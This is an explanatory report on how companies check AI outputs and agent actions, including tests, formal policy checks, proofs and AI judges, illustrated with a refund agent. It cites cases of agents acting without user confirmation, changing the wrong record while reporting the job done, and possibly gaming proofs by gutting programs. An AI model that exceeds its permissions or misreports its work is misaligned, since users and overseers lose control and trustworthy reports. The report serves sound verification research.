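# How companies verify AI outputs and agent actions, and how this limits what they deploy

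## What does it mean to verify AI work, and what do companies do now?

Verification means checking whether a piece of AI work is correct and permitted, before anyone relies on it or soon after. The work may come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers, summaries or code when prompted. It may also come from an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a customer database or a payment system so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Both make mistakes that often look like good work, so a company that wants to use the work needs a way to detect them. Checking can take staff time or computing power, or delay the work.

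### The refund agent

Suppose a customer tells an online kitchenware shop that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. An agent reads the message, finds the order and decides the case using the shop's refund policy. The shop can have the agent draft the decision for an employee to send or change, or let the agent pay the customer directly.

The draft is an output, which has no effect until a person or program uses it. The payment is an action because it changes something, here a bank balance and an order record. An employee can catch a bad draft while it waits in a queue, but a bad payment has already gone out by the time anyone notices it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions real failures of both kinds: a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice (an output), and OpenAI's Operator agent made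 a purchase without its user's confirmation (an action).

Checking an action also means looking at the record it changed, because the agent's own report is weak evidence. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business workflows, including refunds, and found that some agents changed the wrong record and still reported that they had finished the job.

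A gate is a point where work stops unless it passes a check. An employee who approves each draft is a gate, and so is code that blocks any refund larger than the price of the order.

To find out whether a gate works, the shop needs to know the right answer, or ground truth, from a source other than the gate. For the kettle, the ground truth is the decision that a careful person would reach with all the facts and the policy. The gate makes a false acceptance when it allows a refund that the policy forbids, and a false rejection when it blocks a refund that the customer is owed. The shop needs both rates to judge the gate, because a gate that blocks every refund has no false acceptances.

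Ground truth for an agent's work is hard to establish. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, the customer will accept whichever saves more money. The designers wrote each task so that the policy permits only one outcome. A program then compares the final state of the shop's database with that outcome and checks the agent's replies for the required sums of money. This method is fast and objective, but it can still accept bad work. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm, and the database would look the same as if it had asked.

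Checks can also reject good work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in its engineering guidance an agent that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because other researchers had found mistakes in them, such as flawed answers and ambiguous instructions. The same agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks.

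Companies can check an agent against known correct answers mainly before release. The shop can run its agent on last year's refund requests, for which it already knows the correct decisions. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt, and a transcript as the complete record of the attempt. This kind of evaluation produces a rate, such as 94 correct decisions in 100, and the shop can refuse to release any version that scores below a set threshold. This is also a gate, but the agent goes through it only once per version.

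Tomorrow's kettle refund has no answer key, because if the shop already had the right answer, it wouldn't need the agent. The person or system checking the refund has to judge that one case from the evidence at hand, such as the order record, a photograph and the policy. A score of 94% before release helps the shop decide how much checking to do afterwards, but it is a rate across many cases and doesn't show whether the agent got this one right.

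### When checking is cheap

The effort needed to verify AI work depends heavily on the task. If an agent adds up a 300-line invoice, a spreadsheet can recompute the total instantly without anyone having to understand the invoice. A program that sorts orders by delivery date may take an afternoon to write and seconds to run against a set of tests. But if an agent gives an opinion on whether a contract obliges a supplier to pay for cracked kettles, a lawyer checking it has to redo most of the work by reading the contract, working out how a court would probably interpret the clause, and forming a view.

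A single refund request can involve some facts that are easy to verify and others that are very hard to verify. If a customer returns a kettle with a cracked lid, software can check whether the order exists, whether the request came within 30 days and whether the amount matches the price. It can't determine whether the lid cracked during delivery or in the customer's home. Having an employee investigate could cost more than the kettle and still not settle the question.

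Slow feedback also makes AI work harder to verify. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed teams that run agents in real businesses and found that coding is a rare case where checks are fast and automatic, because compilers and test suites return results immediately. A team that automates insurance work learns of errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

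Checks that are quick to run also tend to require work beforehand. The database comparison in *τ-bench* takes almost no time, but Yao and colleagues first ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates to find and remove ambiguous instructions. Among the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed, building a test set in a regulated field could take months of collecting and labelling data. That much preparation makes sense for a shop with a hundred thousand similar refunds a year, but not for a one-off contract question.

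### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the shop compares two refund agents, and both decide 90% of requests correctly. The steady agent gets every ordinary refund right and every gift-card refund wrong, and gift cards make up a tenth of requests. The erratic agent makes its mistakes at random. The shop can use the steady agent if it adds a rule that sends gift-card refunds to an employee, and the rest need little attention. No such rule exists for the erratic agent because any of its decisions might be wrong, so somebody has to check all of them or the shop has to accept the losses.

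Rabanser and colleagues make this argument in general terms and quantify it. Their measure of outcome consistency runs each task several times, takes the success rate p, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64, although their accuracy is identical. When they tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, all had low outcome consistency. Their overall reliability score, which also covers rephrased instructions, technical faults and the agents' confidence in their own work, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The rise in reliability was clearer in customer service than in open-ended research tasks, but the customer-service half of the study used only those 26 airline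 tasks.

An average also counts every error the same, whether it is a clumsy sentence in a reply or a payment of ten times the price. In the customer-service tests, every model's most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund. So, as Rabanser and colleagues put it, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable where nobody reviews its work.

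The usual measure of repeatable success is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced. It is the chance that k repeated runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task has succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

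An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out a good attempt from the failed ones. It is a poor guide to refunds, because a wrong payment is still wrong even if another attempt would have succeeded.

The erratic agent succeeds on each run with probability 0.9. If the runs are independent, the chance that eight in a row succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%, and the chance for twenty is 12%. Its pass@8 is 99.999999%. The steady agent has a pass^8 of 90%, because it gets the same result every time it repeats a task. For a real agent with an average success rate a, pass^k falls between a^k and a, depending on how much its failures cluster on particular tasks.

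AI failures are heavily concentrated in certain workflows. Li and colleagues ran every workflow 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of workflows on all 20 runs. It completed the rest only some of the time or never. If its failures had been spread evenly and at random, it would have completed only about 0.03% of workflows on all 20 runs. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, trailed by only 9 percentage points on single runs but by 30 on workflows completed all 20 times.

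These workflows are hard, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same gap with easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google researchers published the test in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of one original question and three close variants. To pass a family on the strict count, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly in all four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict count.

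| Test | Model | Correct on a single run | Correct on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs of one workflow | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 16 runs over four variants | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Most of the drop appears when a model must also get every variant of a prompt right. When the same prompt is repeated, the best models lose almost nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scores 97.8% on one run and 97.5% when all four runs must be correct. Failure on one variant only weakly predicts failure on the others. If results on the four prompts in a family were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would pass about 77% of families, and it passes 80.5%. By running the kettle request ten times, the shop mostly learns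 how the model handles that request. It learns little about how the model will handle the next customer, who asks about a toaster in different words.

These results don't give an error rate for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had already got wrong. Human testers weren't a perfect standard for comparison either. Individual testers, working without calculators or other aids, got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 attempts. The nine best models did worse with images, passing 83% to 97% of text-only families on the strict count but 64% to 89% of those with pictures. The lower range is probably more relevant to a shop that asks customers to photograph the cracked lid.

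### What companies do now

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of practice, based on a study of working agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams whose systems served real users, 14 in full production and 6 in final pilots. Their online survey drew 306 valid responses, and they based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or on trial.

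Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents which methods already in the system gave them confidence that it consistently produced high-quality output. Respondents could choose more than one: 74% chose human methods, 52% chose methods based on AI models, and 42% chose rule-based checks. Pan and colleagues call the AI-based methods AI judges, meaning language models that grade an AI system's work, but the group also included other techniques, such as comparing several answers to the same question.

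Only 31 people answered this question, because it was in an optional second part of the survey. The 74% is therefore 23 people, and AI judges lead rules by three people. With a sample this small, the 74% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, not counting any bias in who responded.

Pan and colleagues write that 74% of deployed agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question let people tick every method they use, so the answers don't show which one they rely on most. The human category is also broad. It covers expert review, checking citations by hand, feedback from crowds of reviewers, and red teaming, in which people probe a system with misleading prompts to expose its weaknesses. A team that spent one week attacking its agent before launch could tick the same box as a team whose staff approve every case. The figure therefore combines evaluation before release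 with verification in use, and it can't be used to estimate the share of cases that a person inspects.

The interviews help a little because they describe what human experts do at both stages. During development, experts help build test questions. In production, experts act as the last check, as when an agent recommends a fix for a software fault and an engineer carries it out. Of the 16 survey respondents who used AI judges, about 12 also used human review.

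Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system and compare the results. Some had good reasons, since public data hardly exists in regulated fields, and a supplier that tailors its agent to each client would need a new benchmark for each. But these substitutes can miss errors. A shop that relies on complaints to check its refund agent will see its false rejections but miss most of its false acceptances, because customers who receive money they weren't owed have no reason to complain. It also can't calculate pass^k without a set of cases with known answers.

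The sample is skewed. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and through events and a course linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Some companies' policies kept them from taking part. The main results also cover only systems that reached users, so a project that a company dropped because it couldn't check the work would not appear in them. Many of the systems that were included had tight limits on what their agents could do or started with the company's own employees as users. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems, human evaluation became somewhat less common and automated checks relatively more common, which is consistent with companies adding human reviewers once mistakes have real consequences.

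The figures are also a year old, and the interviewed teams were then using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Newer figures mostly describe models or their users rather than company practice. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, whose most frequent concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying its output. Pan and colleagues regard their percentages as qualitative evidence about how teams work, not as fixed rates for the industry, and are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems.

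## What can rules, tests and proofs establish?

A rule-based check is a program with fixed logic that always gives the same result for the same work. It compares the work with something the company already has, such as a list of permitted values, a database or a set of expected results. Stronger checks mostly take more work because somebody has to prepare a more demanding comparison.

Suppose the refund agent fills in a form for each case, with the order number, the items, the amount, its decision and a supporting quotation from the refund policy.

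### Checking one answer

In the weakest check, a program compares the form with a schema, a list of the fields it must contain and the values each field may take. The program rejects a form with a missing order number, a negative amount, or a decision other than "approve", "decline" or "refer". But if the kettle cost $48 and the agent enters $84, the form passes, because 84 is a permitted number.

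A lookup catches that mistake by finding the order number in the shop's database and checking whether the price matches. It also catches order numbers that the agent made up. If the customer bought two kettles and the agent picked the wrong order, the lookup misses the error, since that order exists and its price matches. The lookup also misses errors in the database. If the courier recorded the delivery a week late, the shop will count the 30 days for returns from the wrong date.

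Arithmetic reconciliation recomputes a total from its parts, using the individual amounts and the rule for combining them. If a customer returns a $48 kettle and two $9 mugs, and the order's $5 voucher is deducted, the refund should be $61. The check rejects any other total for those items. But if the agent lists three mugs instead of two, the check accepts a refund of $70, because the sum is correct for the items listed.

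Some arithmetic checks catch only some errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. A quick check is to work out only the last digit, which is 7 because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7. This rejects 138 but accepts 137, which is also wrong. A computer can easily redo the whole sum, but many business rules also catch only some errors. For example, the gate that blocks refunds above the order price accepts every wrong amount below it.

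To check a citation, a program searches the full text of the policy for the words that the agent quoted. This catches quotations that the language model invented, but it doesn't establish that the passage supports the decision. Suppose the policy says, "We do not refund opened kettles unless they arrived damaged." The agent refuses to refund the kettle with the cracked lid and quotes "We do not refund opened kettles". The search finds those words, so the citation passes, even though the rest of the sentence allows the refund.

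The shop could require quotations to be whole sentences, which would fix this case but not one where the exception is on another page. Exact matching also rejects accurate quotations when a line break or hyphen splits a word. A looser match accepts those, but it may also accept "60 days" where the policy has "30 days". The search saves a reviewer from hunting for the passage, but a person or another AI system still has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim.

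### Tests and the code that passes them

Tests check what a program does. If the shop asks a coding agent to write the function that calculates refund deadlines, a test suite runs the function on chosen dates and compares the results with the expected ones. The suite catches any mistake that changes one of those results, but misses mistakes that affect only untested dates. It also doesn't measure whether the next programmer can understand the code.

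METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much this matters. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems, and 265 of those changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

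Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment.

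The 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it is based on 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If the true figure were as low as 55%, a gap of more than 15 points would remain. The tests rarely rejected a correct fix. When maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected fix for only 1 of 27 problems.

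Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, couldn't respond to comments. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. These limits make the study weak evidence about what models can do, but it is still good evidence that passing these tests didn't show a change was acceptable.

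The tests submitted with a code change sometimes can't detect the problem the change is meant to fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 accepted changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them didn't show that the change had any effect. In a closely related sample of 30 accepted changes, 9 brought no significant speedup or made the program slower. Developers can easily catch uninformative tests by running each new test on the old code and requiring it to fail.

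Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests taken from real software projects sometimes reject valid solutions because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution.

One response is to write down what maintainers want. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, built a benchmark for this purpose and describes it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Cognition says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, including whether the change follows the project's conventions. Forty hours per task is reasonable for a benchmark that will be used to test many models, but few companies could spend that long on each change to their own software.

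### Checking an answer against a written policy

Formal policy checking applies logic to ordinary text. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a product of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* sets out the method, which would work like this for the kettle:

1. The shop uploads its refund policy, and language models turn it into variables and rules. "We refund items that arrived damaged if the customer tells us within 30 days of delivery" becomes `(=> (and arrivedDamaged (<= daysSinceDelivery 30)) refundDue)`. The arrow means "if the first part is true, the second part must be true".
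2. A customer writes that a kettle arrived 12 days ago with a cracked lid, and the agent replies that no refund is due. Language models translate the exchange into premises (`arrivedDamaged` is true, `daysSinceDelivery` is 12) and a claim (`refundDue` is false).
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, combines the rule, the premises and the claim. The rule and the premises force `refundDue` to be true, which contradicts the claim. The result is INVALID, with the broken rule attached.

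The solver returns VALID only if it can show that the opposite of the claim leads to a contradiction. Often neither the claim nor its opposite does, so the product needs more than two verdicts.

| Result | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises force the claim to be true | Damaged, 12 days, and the agent approves |
| INVALID | The rules and premises force the claim to be false | Damaged, 12 days, and the agent declines |
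| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | The agent approves, but nobody has mentioned the delivery date |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules | The customer writes that the kettle arrived both damaged and intact |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagree about what the text means | "It came the other week" |

The solver's step is mathematically sound, so errors come from the two translations around it, the first of which turns the policy into formal rules. Suppose a customer reports the damage after 45 days and the agent approves the refund. Most people would read the policy as forbidding this, but the rule in step 1 covers only when a refund is due, not what happens after day 30, so the result is SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. To block the refund, the shop needs a second rule that no refund is due after 30 days. AWS's product produces a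 report that links each rule to its source sentences and scores how completely and faithfully the rules represent the document. The report is meant for staff who know the policy but can't read formal logic, and they have to notice that the second rule is missing.

The second translation turns the conversation into premises and claims. AWS warns that this step "may contain errors" because language models perform it. Several models translate the text independently, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. The shop sets a threshold for this score. Raising it lets fewer wrong translations through but sends more cases back as ambiguous. Even when the models agree, they may all have misread a sentence in the same way. AWS's main advice is to describe each variable precisely. In its example, the description of a variable for length of service should say to convert years into months,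 or "2 years" may not become 24.

A correct translation can still leave out the fact that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to use a fake doctor's note to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the check can return VALID. In the kettle example, the solver takes as given the customer's claim that it arrived damaged, so VALID means only that a refund is due if the lid was already cracked on delivery.

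The product also only returns findings, so the shop has to write the code that blocks a bad reply. Kawada and Kellis's experiments are a reason not to let the agent decide whether to block it. In logic problems, language models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked separately to check them.

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the product. This is the vendor's own best case, so a shop can't use it to estimate the error rate for its own policy. To measure that rate, the shop needs test questions with known answers. AWS encourages customers to write such tests, and its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that works out which changes would make a policy pass them. This saves work but makes the tests more important, because if an employee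 enters the wrong expected answer for gift cards, the feature may change a correct rule to match it.

### Proofs that cover every input

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test suite tries only some of them. There are about 10^24 possible inputs of only ten bytes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 38 million years to test them all. A proof replaces the trials with an argument that holds for any input. A small program called a proof checker takes a precise statement of what is to be proved, a model of the system and the proof itself, and accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this suits language models well. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the checker will reject it and the language model can try again, so nobody has to trust the language model.

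Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The best-known example, seL4, is the core of an operating system and took about 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs use, for example to compress files. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The new proofs mostly show that a program doesn't crash, which is a weaker result than seL4's proof that the code does what its specification requires.

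*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project worked. Many open-source libraries already come with fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem compiled each library and its harness into one program, adding code that turns memory errors into crashes. Software then combined this program with a mathematical model of the processor and operating system to generate the statement to be proved, which was that the program finishes normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it.

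When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version. An agent could cheat by rewriting the program to do almost nothing, so it can't crash. The project penalised repairs to discourage this, and logged and audited all of them. The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

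The proofs cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, although Anthropic and Theorem could raise that limit and redo the proofs. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors. Most importantly, they cover only the calls that the harness makes. Some harnesses check for more than crashes, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file leaves it unchanged, and the proof then covers that too.

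Lim and colleagues built a small library to show how a correct proof can miss a bug. Its read function copies data from a stored stream, and programs are supposed to call it repeatedly until the stream runs out. A faulty line limits each read to the stream's total length instead of its remaining length. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end, into memory it shouldn't touch. The proof that the harness never crashes is correct for every input up to 64 megabytes, but the harness reads only once, so it never triggers the bug.

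Lim and colleagues then looked at 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the harnesses used only 22.1% of each library's functions. They wrote broader harnesses that make calls in any permitted order and use an average of 89.3% of the functions. The researchers work on random testing and are promoting an alternative, but the percentages are simple counts of which functions appear in each harness. They released the broader harnesses as a challenge to others, and nobody has proved them yet. Those proofs would be harder because they have to cover call sequences of any length.

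Errors can also occur in software that a proof assumes is correct. In April 2026, for the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct with a system called Lean. After 105 million trials, the agent had found no memory errors in the proved code, which is an impressive result. But it did find one in Lean's supporting software, which every Lean program relies on. It also found a crash that a malicious archive could trigger in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

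### Checking the specification

A specification defines what counts as correct. It can be a schema, a test suite, a set of policy rules or a theorem. Rule-based checks can establish that the work meets the specification, but not that the specification is what the company wanted. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore asks people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

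An error in a specification can let a false claim pass a proof checker. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that specialises in formal verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec*, taken from a benchmark of AI translation into formal logic. The researchers gave a model a deliberately false statement to translate: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation specified that x was a natural number (a whole number, zero or above). No natural number makes 3^x equal to 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a proof checker would accept it.

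A refund policy can have the same fault if two of its rules contradict each other. AWS's product checks for contradictions and returns IMPOSSIBLE when it finds one. It can't detect a rule that is wrong but consistent with the others, such as a 30-day limit where the shop meant 60 days.

Tolmach and Klaus cite measurements that suggest such faults are common when AI writes the specification. One agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into formal versions. The software accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When leading models wrote specifications of existing software systems, they scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. If a company used the same model to write the policy rules and make the refund decisions, the model could misread the policy the same way in both, and the check would not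 catch the error.

Someone who knows what the company wants has to read the specification, and reread it whenever the policy changes. This is worth the effort only when many cases fall under the same rules.

Size can also rule out a proof. A typical proof in the Anthropic and Theorem project is about 600,000 lines long. Nobody needs to read those lines because Rocq has checked them, but people do need to review the harness. Lim and colleagues left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness that covered them would be too large to review properly.

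Some requirements are hard to specify, however long the specification. Keles argues that correctness gets harder to define precisely the closer software comes to its users. The shop can write a rule for the 30-day limit, but it would struggle to write one for whether a reply to an angry customer is considerate.

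## How reliable is one AI system at checking another?

Some requirements, such as that a reply be considerate, are too vague to check with a rule. For these, a company can use an AI judge, a second language model that grades or approves the agent's work.

Many companies already check AI with AI, and about half of Pan and colleagues' respondents reported doing so. A newer survey by the research firm GWI found UK business leaders using one AI system to check the facts in another's answers (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). It also found that 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. The figure doesn't show how many of those insights had first been checked by a second AI system.

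### Building a judge

To build a judge for refunds, the shop writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the decision follows the policy" and "the reply promises nothing that the agent hasn't done". It also chooses what the judge may see, such as the customer's message, the agent's reply and the order record. The judge then returns a verdict, or a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the decision is to be wrong. If the judge returns a score, the shop also sets a threshold above which it flags decisions. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 will catch more wrong decisions but also flag more right ones. Finally, the shop calibrates the judge by comparing its decisions with those of experienced employees on a sample of past cases.

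An AI judge can detect a problem but misclassify it if its rubric has no suitable category. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored test conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add notes about suspected bugs. It wrote 125 notes across 220 conversations, and 114 of them described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The rubric had no category for these problems, so the judge marked 113 of the 114 as faults of brand voice. None of the notes stopped anything, because the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught.

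The information given to the judge matters just as much. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one inserted fault. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent might pay the right amount without first checking whether the customer was eligible. A judge given only the request and the reply could not distinguish these faulty runs from the matching correct ones, because the text was the same. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

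Even when the judge could see every step, it seldom checked the reply against them. Some replies ended with an invented sentence, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. Deliberately inserted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. When Mohammadi let a language model run the refund desk, a rule-based check found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of those 13. A current model would probably do better than the small one used as the judge, but no model can detect a skipped step from a reply that doesn't mention it.

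### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its specificity is the share of right decisions it passes. (Some researchers count right answers as the positive cases, which swaps the two terms.) Mohammadi also tried a smaller model as a judge, and it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its sensitivity was 99%, but its specificity was zero because it also flagged every correct run.

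Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If employees review the 135 flagged decisions and correct the wrong ones, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. But 95 of the 135 are false alarms, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The share of false alarms rises when the agent makes fewer mistakes. If it made only 10, the same judge would flag 107 decisions, and 99 of them would be false alarms.

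The judge flagged 13.5% of decisions although only 5% were wrong, so the shop can't use the flag rate as the agent's failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The flagged share is made up of wrong decisions that the judge caught and right decisions that it flagged by mistake:

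flagged share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives:

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%. The uncorrected flag rate is higher than the true failure rate when failures are rare and lower when they are common. For this judge, false alarms and missed failures cancel out when a third of decisions are wrong.

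The correction depends heavily on good estimates. If the judge's specificity were 87%, the same 135 flags would mean a failure rate of 0.7%, and if it were 93%, they would mean 8.9%. Sensitivity is hard to estimate because wrong decisions are scarce. A random sample of 200 past refunds would contain about ten, and if the judge caught eight of those, its true sensitivity could be from about 49% to 94%. The shop should therefore look for extra wrong decisions to add to the calibration set. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten decisions of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of. In one of their examples, the equivalent of the shop would need about 200 labelled decisions, half of them wrong, to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points either way.

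*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge brings the denominator close to zero, which makes the result unstable. *PROBE* (2026) reports on a weak judge that checked whether agents had followed written policies. It flagged 159 of 207 cases, while two human annotators found violations in 42. The judge caught 38 of the 42, but its specificity was only 27%. The denominator is then about 0.17, so an error of one point in the flagged share causes an error of about six points in the failure rate. The correction also doesn't work for a gate that flags nothing, like the one on the coffee agent, because it returns zero or a negative number however many defects there are.

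### How judges compare with experts

On some professional work, AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several AI judges marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion in a rubric. The GPT-4.1 judge's agreement with the experts averaged 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.59. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, spending more than an hour on each comparison. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time.

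Speed is the best argument for AI judges. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge took about 10 seconds per refund on one workstation, so it could check 1,000 refunds in about three hours. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and if the shop gives it access to the order database, it can look up every order. Cheap human review can also be less reliable than an AI judge. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared AI judges and crowd workers with experts who had rated summaries. On consistency, the judge Gemma 3 scored 0.65 for agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd workers scored −0.35, which is worse than chance.

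A judge's verdicts can change when the software that runs its model is updated. The reply-only judge first flagged 33 of 100 correct runs, but it flagged 23 of the same 100 when Mohammadi reran it on a newer version of that software. A company should recalibrate its judge after any update, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

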